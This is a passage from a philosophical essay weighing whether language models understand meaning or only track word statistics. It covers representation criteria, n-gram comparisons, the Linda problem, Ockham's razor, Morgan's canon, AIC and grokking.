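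Chen, Gan and colleagues came close to this in 2023. They shifted two models' activations for a city away from the values that matched its real location, and the models became much worse at naming its country. Williams sees two gaps in this evidence. The models had learned only to predict text, so the researchers should have judged them by how well they predicted it rather than by whether their answers were true. The researchers also did not test a rival map based on word patterns, a comparison that Titus's criterion also requires. Williams concludes that language models could meet both conditions but that nobody has yet shown that they do.

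### Robust behaviour

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that are together sufficient for an internal state to represent something: the state carries information about the thing, the system can use that information, using it enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state is part of the mechanism that produces this behaviour. A map of Toronto, for example, carries information about the streets and also about the ink available at the factory that printed it. A driver who uses the map to find an address uses the information about the streets, so for that driver it represents only the streets. If its owner could use it only to soak up spilled milk, it would represent neither the streets nor the ink.

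Behaviour is robust if it survives small changes in circumstances. Yetman chooses this requirement over Shea's emphasis on success because someone who consistently holds an accurate map upside down will consistently get lost, but they still have a map, and it helps explain where they end up.

The main rival hypothesis Yetman considers is that language models are lookup tables that pick stored continuations partly at random. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 cannot answer 13 × 12, so new problems are a good test of this hypothesis. Othello-GPT's developers retrained it on games that excluded a quarter of the possible lines of play. On ordinary games, which included the missing lines, 99.98% of its moves were legal, which stored sequences could not explain.

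A more flexible table might group similar inputs. For example, a translation program with an entry for "kitten" could match "kitty" to it by their shared letters and produce the French *chaton*. Yetman replies that these groups would themselves represent features of the input. That is plausible, but the features in this example are pairs of letters, so the conclusion settles little about meaning. Yetman explicitly leaves open whether language models represent the world or only text. The four conditions therefore rule out Block's machine as a model of how language models work, but a network that represented only patterns of words could meet them, and Titus would still count that network as failing.

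Beckmann and Queloz use Yetman's and Williams's conditions to discuss an internal state that researchers at Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet. The state responded to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and to mentions of it in several languages, and it reached its highest values only for that bridge. When the researchers fixed the state at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. This is good evidence that the state influences what the model writes, but weaker evidence for Williams's second condition, because the intervention made the model's answers worse, and a state that stood for words and images associated with the bridge might have had the same effect.

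In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein survey a wider range of theories and argue that language models meet each theory's main condition for representation. They are more cautious about beliefs and desires, which also require stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence for such dispositions inconclusive.

### Intention, contact and consciousness

Some philosophers think that meaning requires more than any of these accounts provide. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have a definite meaning on a given occasion only if someone intends one. In their example, Sita sees something in a window, takes it for an animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would say that Sita has said something false, even though her listeners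 would naturally take her to mean the equipment. Her intention determines which kind of bat she is talking about. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models have no such intentions, so nothing determines what the models' sentences mean, even though readers can learn from those sentences.

The argument is strongest for ambiguous words, and its extension to all language is more open to dispute. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* describes a bank that sends messages to different customers called Samuel. Each message refers to the right Samuel because the bank and its customers share a standing intention that it should, even if nobody has that customer in mind. A similar shared intention might give meaning to a chatbot's words. But even if a model's sentences meant nothing, the model might still understand what it reads, just as a person who can't speak can understand a conversation.

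Others hold that understanding requires contact with the world, which Bender and Koller's octopus lacks. The comparison with uranium weakens the case for requiring such contact for any single word, but people who learn about uranium from others already have first-hand knowledge of many other things, and a model trained on text has none. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that this is a substantial difference. They deny that adding cameras or a robot body would automatically remove it, since a network could learn patterns in pixels just as it learns patterns in words. They are more interested in recent robot models trained on images, language and movement together, since some of these models' internal states persist because they help the robot act successfully.

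Of the proposed requirements for understanding, consciousness is the hardest to test by experiment. Searle held that an unconscious system can only simulate understanding, and the physicist Roger Penrose has said that understanding, in the normal sense of the word, requires some awareness. Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi argue in 2026 that this view confuses meaning with the experience of meaning. When the mathematician Évariste Galois introduced the concept of a group, it already had countless consequences that nobody had thought of. They conclude that meaning has a structure independent of anyone's experience of it, and that a system can understand by being sensitive to this structure. On their view, language models understand in this way without being conscious.

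Searle could accept the point about groups, because there can be consequences that nobody has thought of even if no unconscious system can grasp them. A textbook on group theory contains many such consequences without grasping any of them. Language models differ from textbooks in responding to context, but it is disputed whether they respond to meaning or to patterns of words. Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi also report that the mathematics of quantum theory describes how concepts combine both in human thought and in text that language models write. Titus would expect this similarity from a system that reproduces the patterns of human writing.

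This argument weakens the assumption that understanding must be conscious. If it is correct, evidence about how a model functions could settle whether the model understands. On Searle and Penrose's view, however, a model could fully meet the Functioning Criterion and still understand nothing.

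## The argument that word statistics explain the behaviour

The Functioning Criterion turns the dispute into a comparison between two explanations of what language models do. Titus argues that the Statistical Hypothesis wins this comparison. Her argument has five steps:

1. People use words systematically and for their meaning, so statistics about where words occur correlate strongly with semantic relationships.
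2. A model that represents these statistics, or learns to predict text from them, will therefore tend to carry semantic information.
3. A model that was sensitive only to these statistics would still produce the meaningful-looking behaviour we observe.
4. We should prefer the simpler of two sufficient explanations, and the statistical explanation is simpler than one that also credits the model with sensitivity to meaning.
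5. The behaviour therefore gives us no good reason to accept the Semantic Hypothesis.

Hardly anyone disputes the first two steps. The argument depends mostly on the claims that statistics are sufficient to explain the behaviour and that they are the simpler explanation, and the second claim has difficulties of its own. Titus holds, without claiming proof, that we should conclude that models lack understanding until someone finds behaviour that statistics cannot plausibly explain, or evidence that meaning guides a model's internal workings.

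Titus replies that the same argument need not make us doubt that other people understand anything, because we have much more evidence about people. We see them act in many situations, we know our own case, and their brains and bodies resemble ours, so it would be strange if only one of us had a mind. Many animals also share much of our biology and evolutionary history. With a chat program, we have only text or pictures on a screen, and people easily read too much into these. Eliza, a simple chat program from 1966, provoked strong reactions in its users, although few people today would say that it understood them.

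Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, start from the opposite presumption. They quote the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who imagined a lifelong pen pal that turns out to be a machine and thought it would be arbitrary to deny that it had a mind for that reason alone. They hold that we may credit a system that seems to have a mind with some mental states until we find a reason not to. Titus thinks she has such a reason, because we already know of another process that could have produced the letters. But that process could have produced them only if word statistics are sufficient for the task.

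### Linda the bank teller

Her most detailed case starts from an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which people read about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She majored in philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and took part in antinuclear demonstrations. People tend to judge Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

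In 2017 the psychologist Sudeep Bhatia tried the Linda problem on three systems that learn a vector for each word, including Word2Vec. He averaged the vectors of the words in Linda's description and did the same for "bank teller" and "feminist bank teller". He then compared the directions of these averages using the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In all three systems, the description was closer to "feminist bank teller" than to "bank teller".

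The systems also neglected base rates much as people do, and they scored well above chance on sets of real-world questions. People were more likely to get a question right when the systems did. Bhatia suggested that vectors of this kind might underlie human judgements like the one about Linda. Titus considers this the most developed behavioural argument for the Semantic Hypothesis, because it compares the pattern of right and wrong answers instead of a single score.

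She nevertheless finds the statistical explanation sufficient. Descriptions like Linda's are more likely to occur near "feminist" than near "bank teller", so a system that tracks only such patterns would give the same answers without needing to represent what it is to be a feminist.

A short calculation supports her. Let d, f and b be vectors of length 1 for the description, "feminist" and "bank teller". Averaging f and b gives a vector in the same direction as f + b, and its cosine with d is

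(d·f + d·b) / |f + b|,

where d·f is the cosine between d and f, and d·b the cosine between d and b. The length |f + b| is at most 2. As long as the top line is positive, the result is therefore at least as high as the average of the two separate cosines. If the description is closer to "feminist" than to "bank teller", that average is already higher than the score for "bank teller" alone. For example, if d·f is 0.6, d·b is 0.2 and the cosine between f and b is 0.3, the combination scores about 0.50. The supposed error follows from averaging, and the calculation never compares two probabilities.

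The claim that statistics are sufficient looks right for word vectors, because we can follow the whole calculation and nothing in it needs a semantic explanation. Extending the claim to language models is a much larger step, since they compute new activations for every context through many layers. Titus takes this step by proposing that a model such as GPT-3 plausibly encodes "more fine-grained and contextualized information of the same kind". The Linda case doesn't support this proposal, because it doesn't involve such a model.

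### Summaries, truthfulness and pictures

Titus lists several ways a model might summarise an article without grasping what it means, even though summarising seems to require that. Writers repeat their main terms, announce their main points with phrases like "I will argue that", and often put the most general information at the start of a paragraph. A model trained on articles paired with their summaries could learn to use these cues. It could also learn that certain short texts tend to occur in the same contexts as certain longer ones, and for common topics it may have seen a very similar article before.

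She adds that many summaries are poor, especially on obscure subjects. In a test she calls very unscientific, she asked ChatGPT to summarise part of a draft of her paper. It wrote about "Statistical Outcome Models", a term she never uses, and focused on representation, although the section was about how systems function.

Word statistics could conceivably explain the summaries through the cues she lists, but she does not test whether those cues are enough. A researcher could remove the signposts from an article, move its main point to the middle of a paragraph, and see whether the summary still included it. If it did, the cues she lists would not be the whole explanation. The complaint about quality concerns a chatbot from 2023 and would not apply to a system that summarised obscure papers well.

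Titus next considers InstructGPT. She attributes nearly all of its gain in truthfulness to uninformative answers, so she infers that the training had probably only suppressed some outputs without making the model sensitive to meaning. But Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that InstructGPT gave answers that were both truthful and informative about twice as often as GPT-3. Her example of an uninformative answer, "I have no comment", comes from a separate trial in which they instructed the models to reply this way when unsure. InstructGPT did tend to give truthful but uninformative answers in that trial. Titus also writes that the raters put truthfulness and harmlessness before helpfulness, but Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness during training and reversed the order only for the final evaluation.

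The improvement was still modest. In their detailed results, Ouyang and colleagues call it "small but significant", and their smallest model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. According to *TruthfulQA* (2021), which introduced the test, a simple extrapolation suggests that even an InstructGPT model with 10²⁰ parameters would score only 48%, compared with 95% for people. (The largest real one had 175 billion parameters.)

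In tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. A model could make up less by understanding the text or just by staying closer to its wording. The corrected results therefore do not show that human feedback made the model sensitive to meaning, but they remove the evidence Titus gave that it had not.

Titus last considers an objection based on image generators such as DALL-E. Unlike the word "rectangular", which is not rectangular, a picture of a dollar bill can have right-angled corners, just as the bill does. A system that learns which shapes go with the caption "dollar bill" might therefore seem to learn something about dollar bills themselves. Titus gives three replies. First, pictures do not share most of the properties they depict. For example, a picture of a cat is not a cat. Second, a dollar bill seen at an angle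 looks like a trapezoid, and one in the style of Salvador Dalí may have no sharp corners, so the system probably tracks something more complicated than right angles. Third, even if the system did track right angles, it would respond in the same way whether or not the depicted object had them, so the object's own shape would make no difference to how the system works.

The variety of shapes could also count against her argument. Most of the trapezoids are views of a rectangle from different angles. A system that drew the correct trapezoid for each new viewpoint might be encoding a rectangular object and a point of view, which would be a semantic explanation of the kind she rejects. She points out that DALL-E 2 was poor at spatial relations. In ten attempts, it never correctly drew a red ball on a blue pyramid that was behind a car above a toaster. This is fair evidence about what DALL-E 2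 could do in 2022, but not about how such systems learn.

### What counts as a statistic?

Titus includes among her statistics the probability that a given word comes next. Every good text predictor is sensitive to this probability, however it estimates it. Someone who hears half of a friend's sentence, understands it and guesses the last word is also estimating this probability. If "statistics" covers anything that helps to predict text, then statistics are sufficient to explain the behaviour, but the predictor may still make its estimates by understanding the text. The Statistical Hypothesis is a rival to the Semantic Hypothesis only if it specifies which statistics a model uses.

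The best-known candidates are n-grams, which are sequences of n tokens. To predict what follows "the tired dog", an n-gram model counts how often each token came after those words in its training text and divides by the number of times the words occurred:

P(slept | the tired dog) = count(the tired dog slept) / count(the tired dog + any token).

If the exact phrase is rare, the model can ignore a word and count what follows "the dog". It can also count what follows "the ___ dog", with any word in the blank.

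In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) measured how well rules like these match the predictions of a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. He trained a transformer with 160 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. For each token in 100 new stories, he applied up to 378 rules to the preceding tokens, picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the network's, and checked whether the two agreed on the most likely next token. He also tested a single "back-off" rule, which always uses the longest run of preceding tokens that occurs in the training text.

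| Agreement with the network's top prediction | 1 token of context | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 7 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest rule, picked for each prediction | 30.0% | 54.3% | 68.8% | 78.0% |
| Back-off rule | 30.0% | 48.7% | 54.6% | 56.7% |

With a slightly different measure of closeness, the best figure rises to 79%. For a larger network trained on Wikipedia, it was 68%.

These figures are high for such simple rules, and they show that much of what a small model predicts is close to what counting would predict. But the 78% depends on choosing the closest of 378 rules after seeing the network's answer, and a match found that way does not explain the prediction. Hindsight raises agreement even with very few rules. When Nguyen allowed only unbroken runs of up to seven preceding tokens, but picked the best length afterwards, agreement was 65.6%, nine points higher than with the back-off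 rule, which uses the same runs but fixes the choice in advance.

Nguyen says the rules describe the network's predictions but do not explain them. For an explanation, we would need to know beforehand which rule applies and why. He also found that during training, the predictions first moved closer to rules that use up to four tokens and then away from them, while they kept moving closer to rules that use six or seven. He considers it clear that the best models go well beyond n-grams. In his view, answering a request for a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics requires "a high-level conceptual understanding of language".

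There is also some evidence that transformers are not naturally suited to counting word sequences. According to *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024), a transformer can in principle encode any n-gram model. But when researchers trained transformers on artificial n-gram languages with arbitrary probabilities, the transformers learned these languages less well than methods that simply count n-grams. The fact that a network can represent a model is therefore weak evidence that it will learn it.

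Titus is not committed to n-grams, and she could adopt Nguyen's suggestion that large models apply rules to categories of words as well as to individual words. A network can form a category such as "words that behave like *dog*" from word positions alone, so a rule about this category could still be statistical. But if the rules also had to keep track of which dog in a story bit which, which one is now at the vet, and what its owner knows about it, they would look more and more like a description of the situation in the story. To say that such rules are still about word placement, Titus would have to explain where statistical rules end and semantic ones begin. Her distinction between tracking words and tracking the things they refer to is clear in principle, but she doesn't apply it to rules this complex.

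### Storing text or modelling it

Søgaard argues that language models need some grasp of meaning because they cannot memorise enough text to do without it. He imagines a model that has to complete a line from a Shakespeare sonnet, "Look in thy mirror and tell the face thou ____". A model that has memorised the poem can supply "viewest". But models can memorise only a small fraction of their training text, and they also handle text they have never seen, so in most cases they have to guess. Søgaard writes that "such guessing requires semantics", and he holds that guessing well requires a model of the world.

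A table of stored continuations cannot cover all the text a language model encounters. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000⁷, or about 8 × 10³², possible sequences of seven tokens. Only a tiny fraction of them ever occur, but enough do that nearly every long passage contains some that are new to the model.

This refutes the idea that models merely look up text, but the Statistical Hypothesis does not depend on that idea. The back-off rule also handles new passages, by using the part that has appeared before, and nobody would say that it understands them. In Søgaard's own example, a reader expects a verb ending in "-est" after "thou", and "mirror" and "face" make a verb of seeing likely. A reader with no idea what the poem is about could therefore get close to "viewest" through grammar and word association.

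Søgaard also argues that models learn inferential semantics, the part of meaning that lies in relations between expressions, such as "poodle" implying "dog". Models do very well on tests of such relations, and he finds it odd to deny that they have learned them. He concedes that the boundary with syntax is unclear, since a model that separates verbs from nouns may look very much like one that separates processes from things. So although limited memory forces a model to find regularities more compact than its training text, we can't tell from this whether they are regularities in how people place words or in what the words are about.

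### Two descriptions of one system

A different objection accepts the statistical explanation but denies that it excludes a semantic one. We can explain why someone reached for an umbrella by describing her nerves and muscles or by saying that she thought it would rain, and most people accept both explanations. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that the same may hold for language models. They write that a rival explanation debunks a mental one only if the two compete, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and the rival is better. Saying that a model is "only multiplying matrices" does not compete with a mental explanation, unless saying that a brain is "only neurons firing" also rules out human thought. Anyone who uses this argument against machines has to explain why it does not apply to people.

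*LLMs as Function Approximators* (2024) describes models at a level between arithmetic and psychology. When a user asks for a French translation of a sentence, we can describe the model as completing a text, but also as computing a function that takes English sentences to French ones with the same meaning. Both descriptions may be true of the same process. The second refers to meaning, but it requires only a semantic relationship between the input and output, and leaves open whether the model understands either.

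Titus has a good reply to part of this. Her criterion allows a system that understands to run on formal properties, so the fact that a model runs on arithmetic does not rule out understanding. She asks whether its internal states track meaning or word statistics, and these two answers can conflict. In Williams's proposed experiment, for example, changing a model's activations would have different effects depending on whether the model relied on the real capitals or on common word pairs.

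The argument that word statistics explain the behaviour works only if its proponent says which statistics the model's internal states are supposed to track. Keeping track of which city is the capital is one way for a model to predict the next token, so both descriptions can be true of the same model.

### What the training objective leaves open

Titus thinks the most straightforward assumption is that a model trained to predict text is sensitive to the properties that bear directly on prediction, which are facts about word placement. That means inferring how a model works from how engineers train it. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that the inference is weak, because "predict the next token" covers a huge range of tasks. These include arithmetic, as in predicting what follows "2 + 2 =", and logic, as in predicting the last word of "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates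 is ...". With the same training objective, a network might learn to add, memorise common sums or do some of each.

Training a network to predict text favours whatever method predicts best, so it favours word patterns only where they predict as well as anything else the network can learn. Similarly, a teacher who marks only final answers can't be sure how her pupils reached them. Pupils who memorise the sums in the textbook will score as well as pupils who can add if the test repeats those sums, but worse if it includes many new ones.

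Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, respond to the slogan that models "can only predict next tokens". They regard next-token prediction as a method by which a system acquires a language, which implies nothing about how the system then uses it. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, use the name "Justaism" for the habit of dismissing models as "just" something simple without specifying what capacity they lack. Titus does specify the capacity she thinks models lack, but her evidence that they lack it comes largely from the training objective.

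Grzankowski and colleagues also object that training history explains too little. Whatever a model writes, we can say afterwards that it learned to predict text, but we could not have known from this in advance whether it could work out what a character in a story falsely believes. If we suppose instead that the model can keep track of beliefs, we expect it to succeed on other stories of the same kind, and we can check. Grzankowski and colleagues make an exception for reports of conscious experience. Human writing contains many such reports, so a model's training plausibly explains why it produces them even if it has no experiences.

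A defender of the Statistical Hypothesis could answer that it does make predictions. It implies that models will fail where word patterns are a poor guide to meaning, as DALL-E 2 did with the ball and the pyramid. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that these predictions come from the claim that the model's mechanism is to match superficial patterns. The training history is equally compatible with a deeper mechanism. If Titus relies on the predictions, she needs evidence that the model uses the superficial one.

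Failures can provide some of that evidence, but they are hard to interpret. Models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", mainly because they receive the word as a few tokens and not as letters, which is more a problem of perception than of reasoning. An old riddle provides better evidence. A father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon refuses to operate on his injured son, saying "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. When people changed the riddle so that the mother died in the crash, models still answered that the surgeon was the mother. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this with a mistake people make when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Many answer "two" without noticing that it was Noah. In both cases, a familiar pattern seems to have overridden the wording of the question. This shows that the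 pattern can determine an answer, but the Moses mistake is not a reason to conclude that people never understand what they read.

### Models trained on checkable answers

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, it said that the program sometimes wrote plausible but incorrect answers, and that this was hard to fix partly because there was "currently no source of truth" in the stage of training that used human rankings. Titus took this as confirmation that the training had not made the model sensitive to what words mean.

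The remark no longer applies to all of a model's training, because developers now have a source of truth for calculations and computer code. If a model has to multiply 47 by 86, a hurried human rater might accept "4,032", but the checking software rewards only "4,042".

This weakens Titus's argument but does not reverse it. If text prediction leaves open which mechanism a network learns, a reward for correct answers does too. A checker compares a result with the expected one, and a network might pass by manipulating symbols according to rules, as a pocket calculator does. Training on sums and programs also gives little reason to think that a model understands words such as "grief" or "Cambodia", for which no simple checker exists. Whether her criticism still applies to a 2026 model depends on how much of the model's ability comes from the later training, and on what that training changed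 inside it.

The models' achievements more directly challenge the claim that word statistics are sufficient to explain their behaviour. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from experts in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run its own programs, gave the correct final answer to 98% of them. Without internet access, it still answered 92% correctly.

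One problem concerns a black string, a stretched-out relative of a black hole, and its answer is a number that nobody could plausibly guess. Solving it means finding or recalling a paper on a similar problem in five dimensions, working out how the equations change in four, and writing a program that solves them without breaking down at their singular points. One of the physicists who wrote the earlier paper needed about a day to do this.

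Some details support the sceptic. Chandra and colleagues describe the problems as "turn-the-crank" research, which applies known techniques to a slightly different case. They infer that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature, because most systems did almost as well without the internet. They cannot rule out that some answers leaked, because some of the experts had used AI tools to work on their own problems. They also note that AI systems working on their own have not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics, although most physicists never make one either.

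Even if a model has memorised papers, they do not contain the answers. The model has to select the relevant equations, adapt them to the new case and detect where they fail. A statistical explanation has to cover these steps too, and counts of short token sequences cannot explain them. If Titus replied that the model had learned patterns in how physicists adapt equations, she would need to say how using those patterns differs from following the mathematics. For mathematical symbols, a semantic explanation now looks at least as natural as hers, much as it does for the numerals in a calculator. The case for the physics is less clear, because Chandra and colleagues graded only the final numbers. A model could earn full marks for a problem about electrons whether its internal states tracked electrons or only the equations that physicists write about them.

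## Whether simplicity favours the statistical explanation

Even if word statistics are sufficient to explain what language models do, we need a reason to prefer that explanation to a semantic one that fits equally well. Titus prefers it because it is "simpler and more parsimonious". Both sides agree that the models respond to where words occur, so adding a response to meaning looks unnecessary.

This is an appeal to Ockham's razor. In *Ockham's Razor*, Sober (2026) treats it as a family of principles that need different justifications and sometimes conflict. Psychologists have used the razor both to attack and to defend the idea that chimpanzees know what others see.

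"Simpler" can mean that an explanation assumes fewer kinds of thing, has fewer adjustable parameters, takes less space to state, or credits a system with a less sophisticated psychology. An explanation can be simpler in one of these senses and more complex in another. If we explain someone's correct answers to multiplication problems by saying that they memorised them, we credit them with no ability to multiply. But the table would need a million entries to cover every product of two whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, while the instructions for long multiplication fit on a page.

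The Statistical Hypothesis assumes fewer kinds of thing, because it leaves out internal states whose function is to represent meanings. It also attributes a less sophisticated psychology to the models. Nobody has written out a full statistical explanation of a large model, so it is unknown whether one would be shorter or have fewer parameters.

### Silence and denial

John Stuart Mill held that explaining an event by A and B is pointless when A is enough. Sober calls this a razor of silence because it leaves open whether B is true. Under a razor of denial, we would also conclude that B is false. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) draws on the same distinction and urges scientists to state which version they rely on.

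Titus seems to need both silence and denial. Silence is enough to support her claim that the models' behaviour gives us no good reason to credit them with understanding. But she also concludes that we should reject the Semantic Hypothesis, which requires denial.

Probability theory supports only silence. Let W be the claim that a model tracks word patterns and M the claim that it tracks meaning. Then

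P(W and M) ≤ P(W),

because two claims can't be more probable together than one of them is alone. This holds whatever the evidence, even for a model that certainly tracks meaning, so it can't be a reason to think that a model doesn't. For denial, we would need to show that "W and not M" is more probable than "W and M", and no law of probability guarantees that. Sober, in *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds*, compares this with a basket of apples. The basket is always at least as likely to hold one or more apples as two or more. Whether it is more likely to hold exactly one than exactly two depends on what people put in baskets.

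Titus's main evidence about what this basket contains is that engineers train the models to predict text. As the previous section argued, this fact leaves open which mechanism a model learns.

### Morgan's canon

Psychologists have argued about this for longer with animals. In 1894 Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed the rule, now known as Morgan's canon, that we should never attribute an action to a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain it. Morgan's dog once lifted a gate latch with its head by accident, and in time learned to open the gate this way. Someone who saw only the finished trick might have thought the dog understood latches.

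Titus's argument has the same form, with word statistics as the lower faculty. But Morgan did not clearly intend his canon as a principle of simplicity, though most readers now treat it as one. Halina (2026) points out in *Morgan's Canon* that he warned that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth". He thought explanations often seem simple because they appeal to familiar human traits. For example, "the dog knew how the latch worked" is shorter than a history of lucky accidents.

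Halina also describes how the canon supports different conclusions under different notions of simplicity. If we want to posit the fewest mental processes, we should say that chimpanzees learn only by association. But chimpanzees are so closely related to us that positing the fewest evolutionary changes may mean crediting them with humanlike causal learning as well.

Clatterbuck and Sober (2025) reconstruct Morgan's own argument for the canon in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*. Morgan assumed that an animal with a higher faculty must also have the lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. If the lower faculty already produces all the useful behaviour, the higher one would bring no new advantage and so would not evolve.

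Something similar might hold for networks, with training in place of natural selection. Tracking meaning would help a network only where word patterns predict text less well, as they might in a story about an unusual situation. So even on Morgan's reasoning, the sceptic has to show that word patterns suffice across the whole range of text.

### Counting parameters

Sober's main criticism of the canon is that it concerns the kind of thing an explanation mentions, whereas the best-understood defence of simplicity concerns how many adjustable parameters it has. A model with more parameters can match existing data more closely, but often by fitting accidents that won't recur. In the 1970s the statistician Hirotugu Akaike proved a result that allows for this. In its usual form, the Akaike information criterion is

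AIC = 2k − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of adjustable parameters and L is the probability that the model gives to the data once those parameters fit as well as they can. Lower scores are better.

Imagine that researchers want to predict how a language model will answer questions about short stories. One team writes a patchwork of surface rules with 40 adjustable numbers, such as how strongly the word "not" favours a particular answer. Another team assumes that the model keeps track of who did what in each story, and needs only six. With invented figures for how well they fit, the comparison looks like this:

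| Explanation | k | ln L | 2k | −2 ln L | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patchwork of surface rules | 40 | −100 | 80 | 200 | 280 |
| Structured model | 6 | −110 | 12 | 220 | 232 |

The patchwork fits better, making the observed answers e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times more probable than the structured model does. But the penalty for its 34 extra parameters outweighs this advantage, so the structured model scores better by 48 points. The patchwork would score better only if its ln L were above −76.

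These numbers show only that the explanation with the more sophisticated psychology can be the simpler one. If the surface rules had needed six parameters and the structured model had needed 40, the same formula would have favoured the rules.

Sober applies the idea to experiments by Brian Hare and colleagues. A low-ranking chimpanzee could see two pieces of food, but a barrier hid one of them from a dominant chimpanzee. The low-ranking chimpanzee tended to go for the hidden piece, but it had no such preference when the barrier was transparent. In other versions, it preferred food that only it had seen the experimenters hide.

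One explanation is that the chimpanzee has a separate belief about each physical situation: whether there is an opaque barrier, whether there is a transparent one, and whether the dominant was present when the food was hidden. Sober's version of this explanation has six adjustable probabilities. If the chimpanzee instead forms a single belief about whether the dominant saw the food, the model needs only two. The six-parameter model will fit the data better, but the two-parameter model may still get the better score.

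One objection is that a chimpanzee has to notice the barrier before it can work out what the dominant saw, so the mind-reading explanation includes everything in the rival explanation plus an extra step. Sober replies that this step adds no adjustable parameters if what the chimpanzee notices reliably produces the belief. *Chimpanzee Mindreading and the Value of Parsimonious Mental Models* (2015) argues that his approach does not adequately answer this "logical problem".

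Titus's argument depends on the same thought, since a network that tracks meaning must do so through words. Suppose a model can recognise ten descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge and use each in ten kinds of reply. Connecting each description directly to each kind of reply would take 100 links, but connecting them all through one internal state would take 20. The semantic explanation may therefore require fewer links, even though it refers to the bridge as well as the words.

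But the saving comes from having one shared state, whether that state represents the bridge or only a class of phrases that people use interchangeably. Sober makes a related point about children, who start sorting objects into categories at about the age when they start asking what everything is called. The correlation is evidence of a common cause, but it doesn't show what that cause is. Counting parameters can therefore give a reason to prefer a shared state to a patchwork of surface rules without showing that the state represents anything in the world.

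Even the best AIC score would not be enough to meet Titus's criterion, which requires a causal explanation. AIC estimates how accurately a model will predict new data, and a model known to be false can be expected to predict better than a true one. Belot (2016), in *Sober as a Judge*, more broadly doubts that such criteria can justify a preference for simplicity.

### What to count in an explanation of a network

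To compare the simplicity of the hypotheses, we can count how many free choices each explanation of the network needs to fit the data. Counting the network's own parameters doesn't help, because the network has the same number of them whether or not it understands anything.

For example, in the comparison described in the previous section, Nguyen matched each of a small network's predictions to the closest of up to 378 rules. The rules are simple, but reproducing the matches also requires knowing which rule to use for each prediction. If all 378 were equally likely, recording each choice would take log₂ 378, or about 8.6 bits, which adds up to about 8,600 bits over 1,000 predictions. A sceptic who offered the matches as an explanation would have to count these bits as well as the rules.

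The length of an explanation also depends on the vocabulary available. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that an equation can be simple in one coordinate system and complicated in another. "It names the country's capital" is a short description of what a model does, but only because we already have the concept of a capital. The same description would be very long if it were written as facts about where words occur. A sceptic could fairly reply that the short version leaves out how a network comes to represent capitals, and that explaining this would make it longer.

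Bayesian statistics gives another reason to prefer simple explanations. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* explains that a flexible hypothesis spreads its probability over many possible observations, so it gives less to the one that occurs. If "statistics" can include anything that helps to predict text, the Statistical Hypothesis would fit almost any behaviour and so would gain little support from the behaviour we see. The claim that a model can only count short sequences of words rules out far more, and would gain more support if its predictions turned out to be right.

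Finally, a short explanation may describe the wrong process. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, regard explanations as a kind of compression. They distinguish an explanation that gives the same outputs as a network from one whose intermediate steps also match the network's activations. Only the second kind describes how the network works. For example, long multiplication can compactly explain a pupil's correct answers, but that explanation is false if the pupil memorised the answers from a table.

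### Networks that become simpler

One kind of experiment concerns the simplicity of the network itself, rather than the simplicity of our explanation of it. In an effect called grokking, a network can keep failing on new examples long after it has memorised its training examples, then begin to get the new ones right after much more training.

Beckmann and Queloz describe a study by Neel Nanda and colleagues, who trained a small transformer to add numbers "modulo 113", which means that totals start again from 0 at 113, much as hours start again on a clock. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which is 13 more than 113, so the answer is 13. The network soon got all its training examples right but did badly on new sums. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%.

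The researchers found that the network had learned to treat each number as an angle and to add two numbers by combining their rotations, so that the answer wrapped around the circle automatically. They disabled parts of the network at different points in training to measure the memorised answers and the general method separately. The general method had formed gradually alongside the memorised answers, but accuracy on new sums became nearly perfect only when training removed the memorised answers.

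DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, measured how complex such networks are during training. Their starting point is the principle of minimum description length, on which the best model M of some data D is the one with the smallest total

H(D | M) + C(M),

where C(M) is the length of the model's own description and H(D | M) is the information still needed to recover the data once we have the model. A lookup table brings the second quantity down to zero, but the table is as long as the data it stores, so it saves nothing. A general rule can be much shorter than the data.

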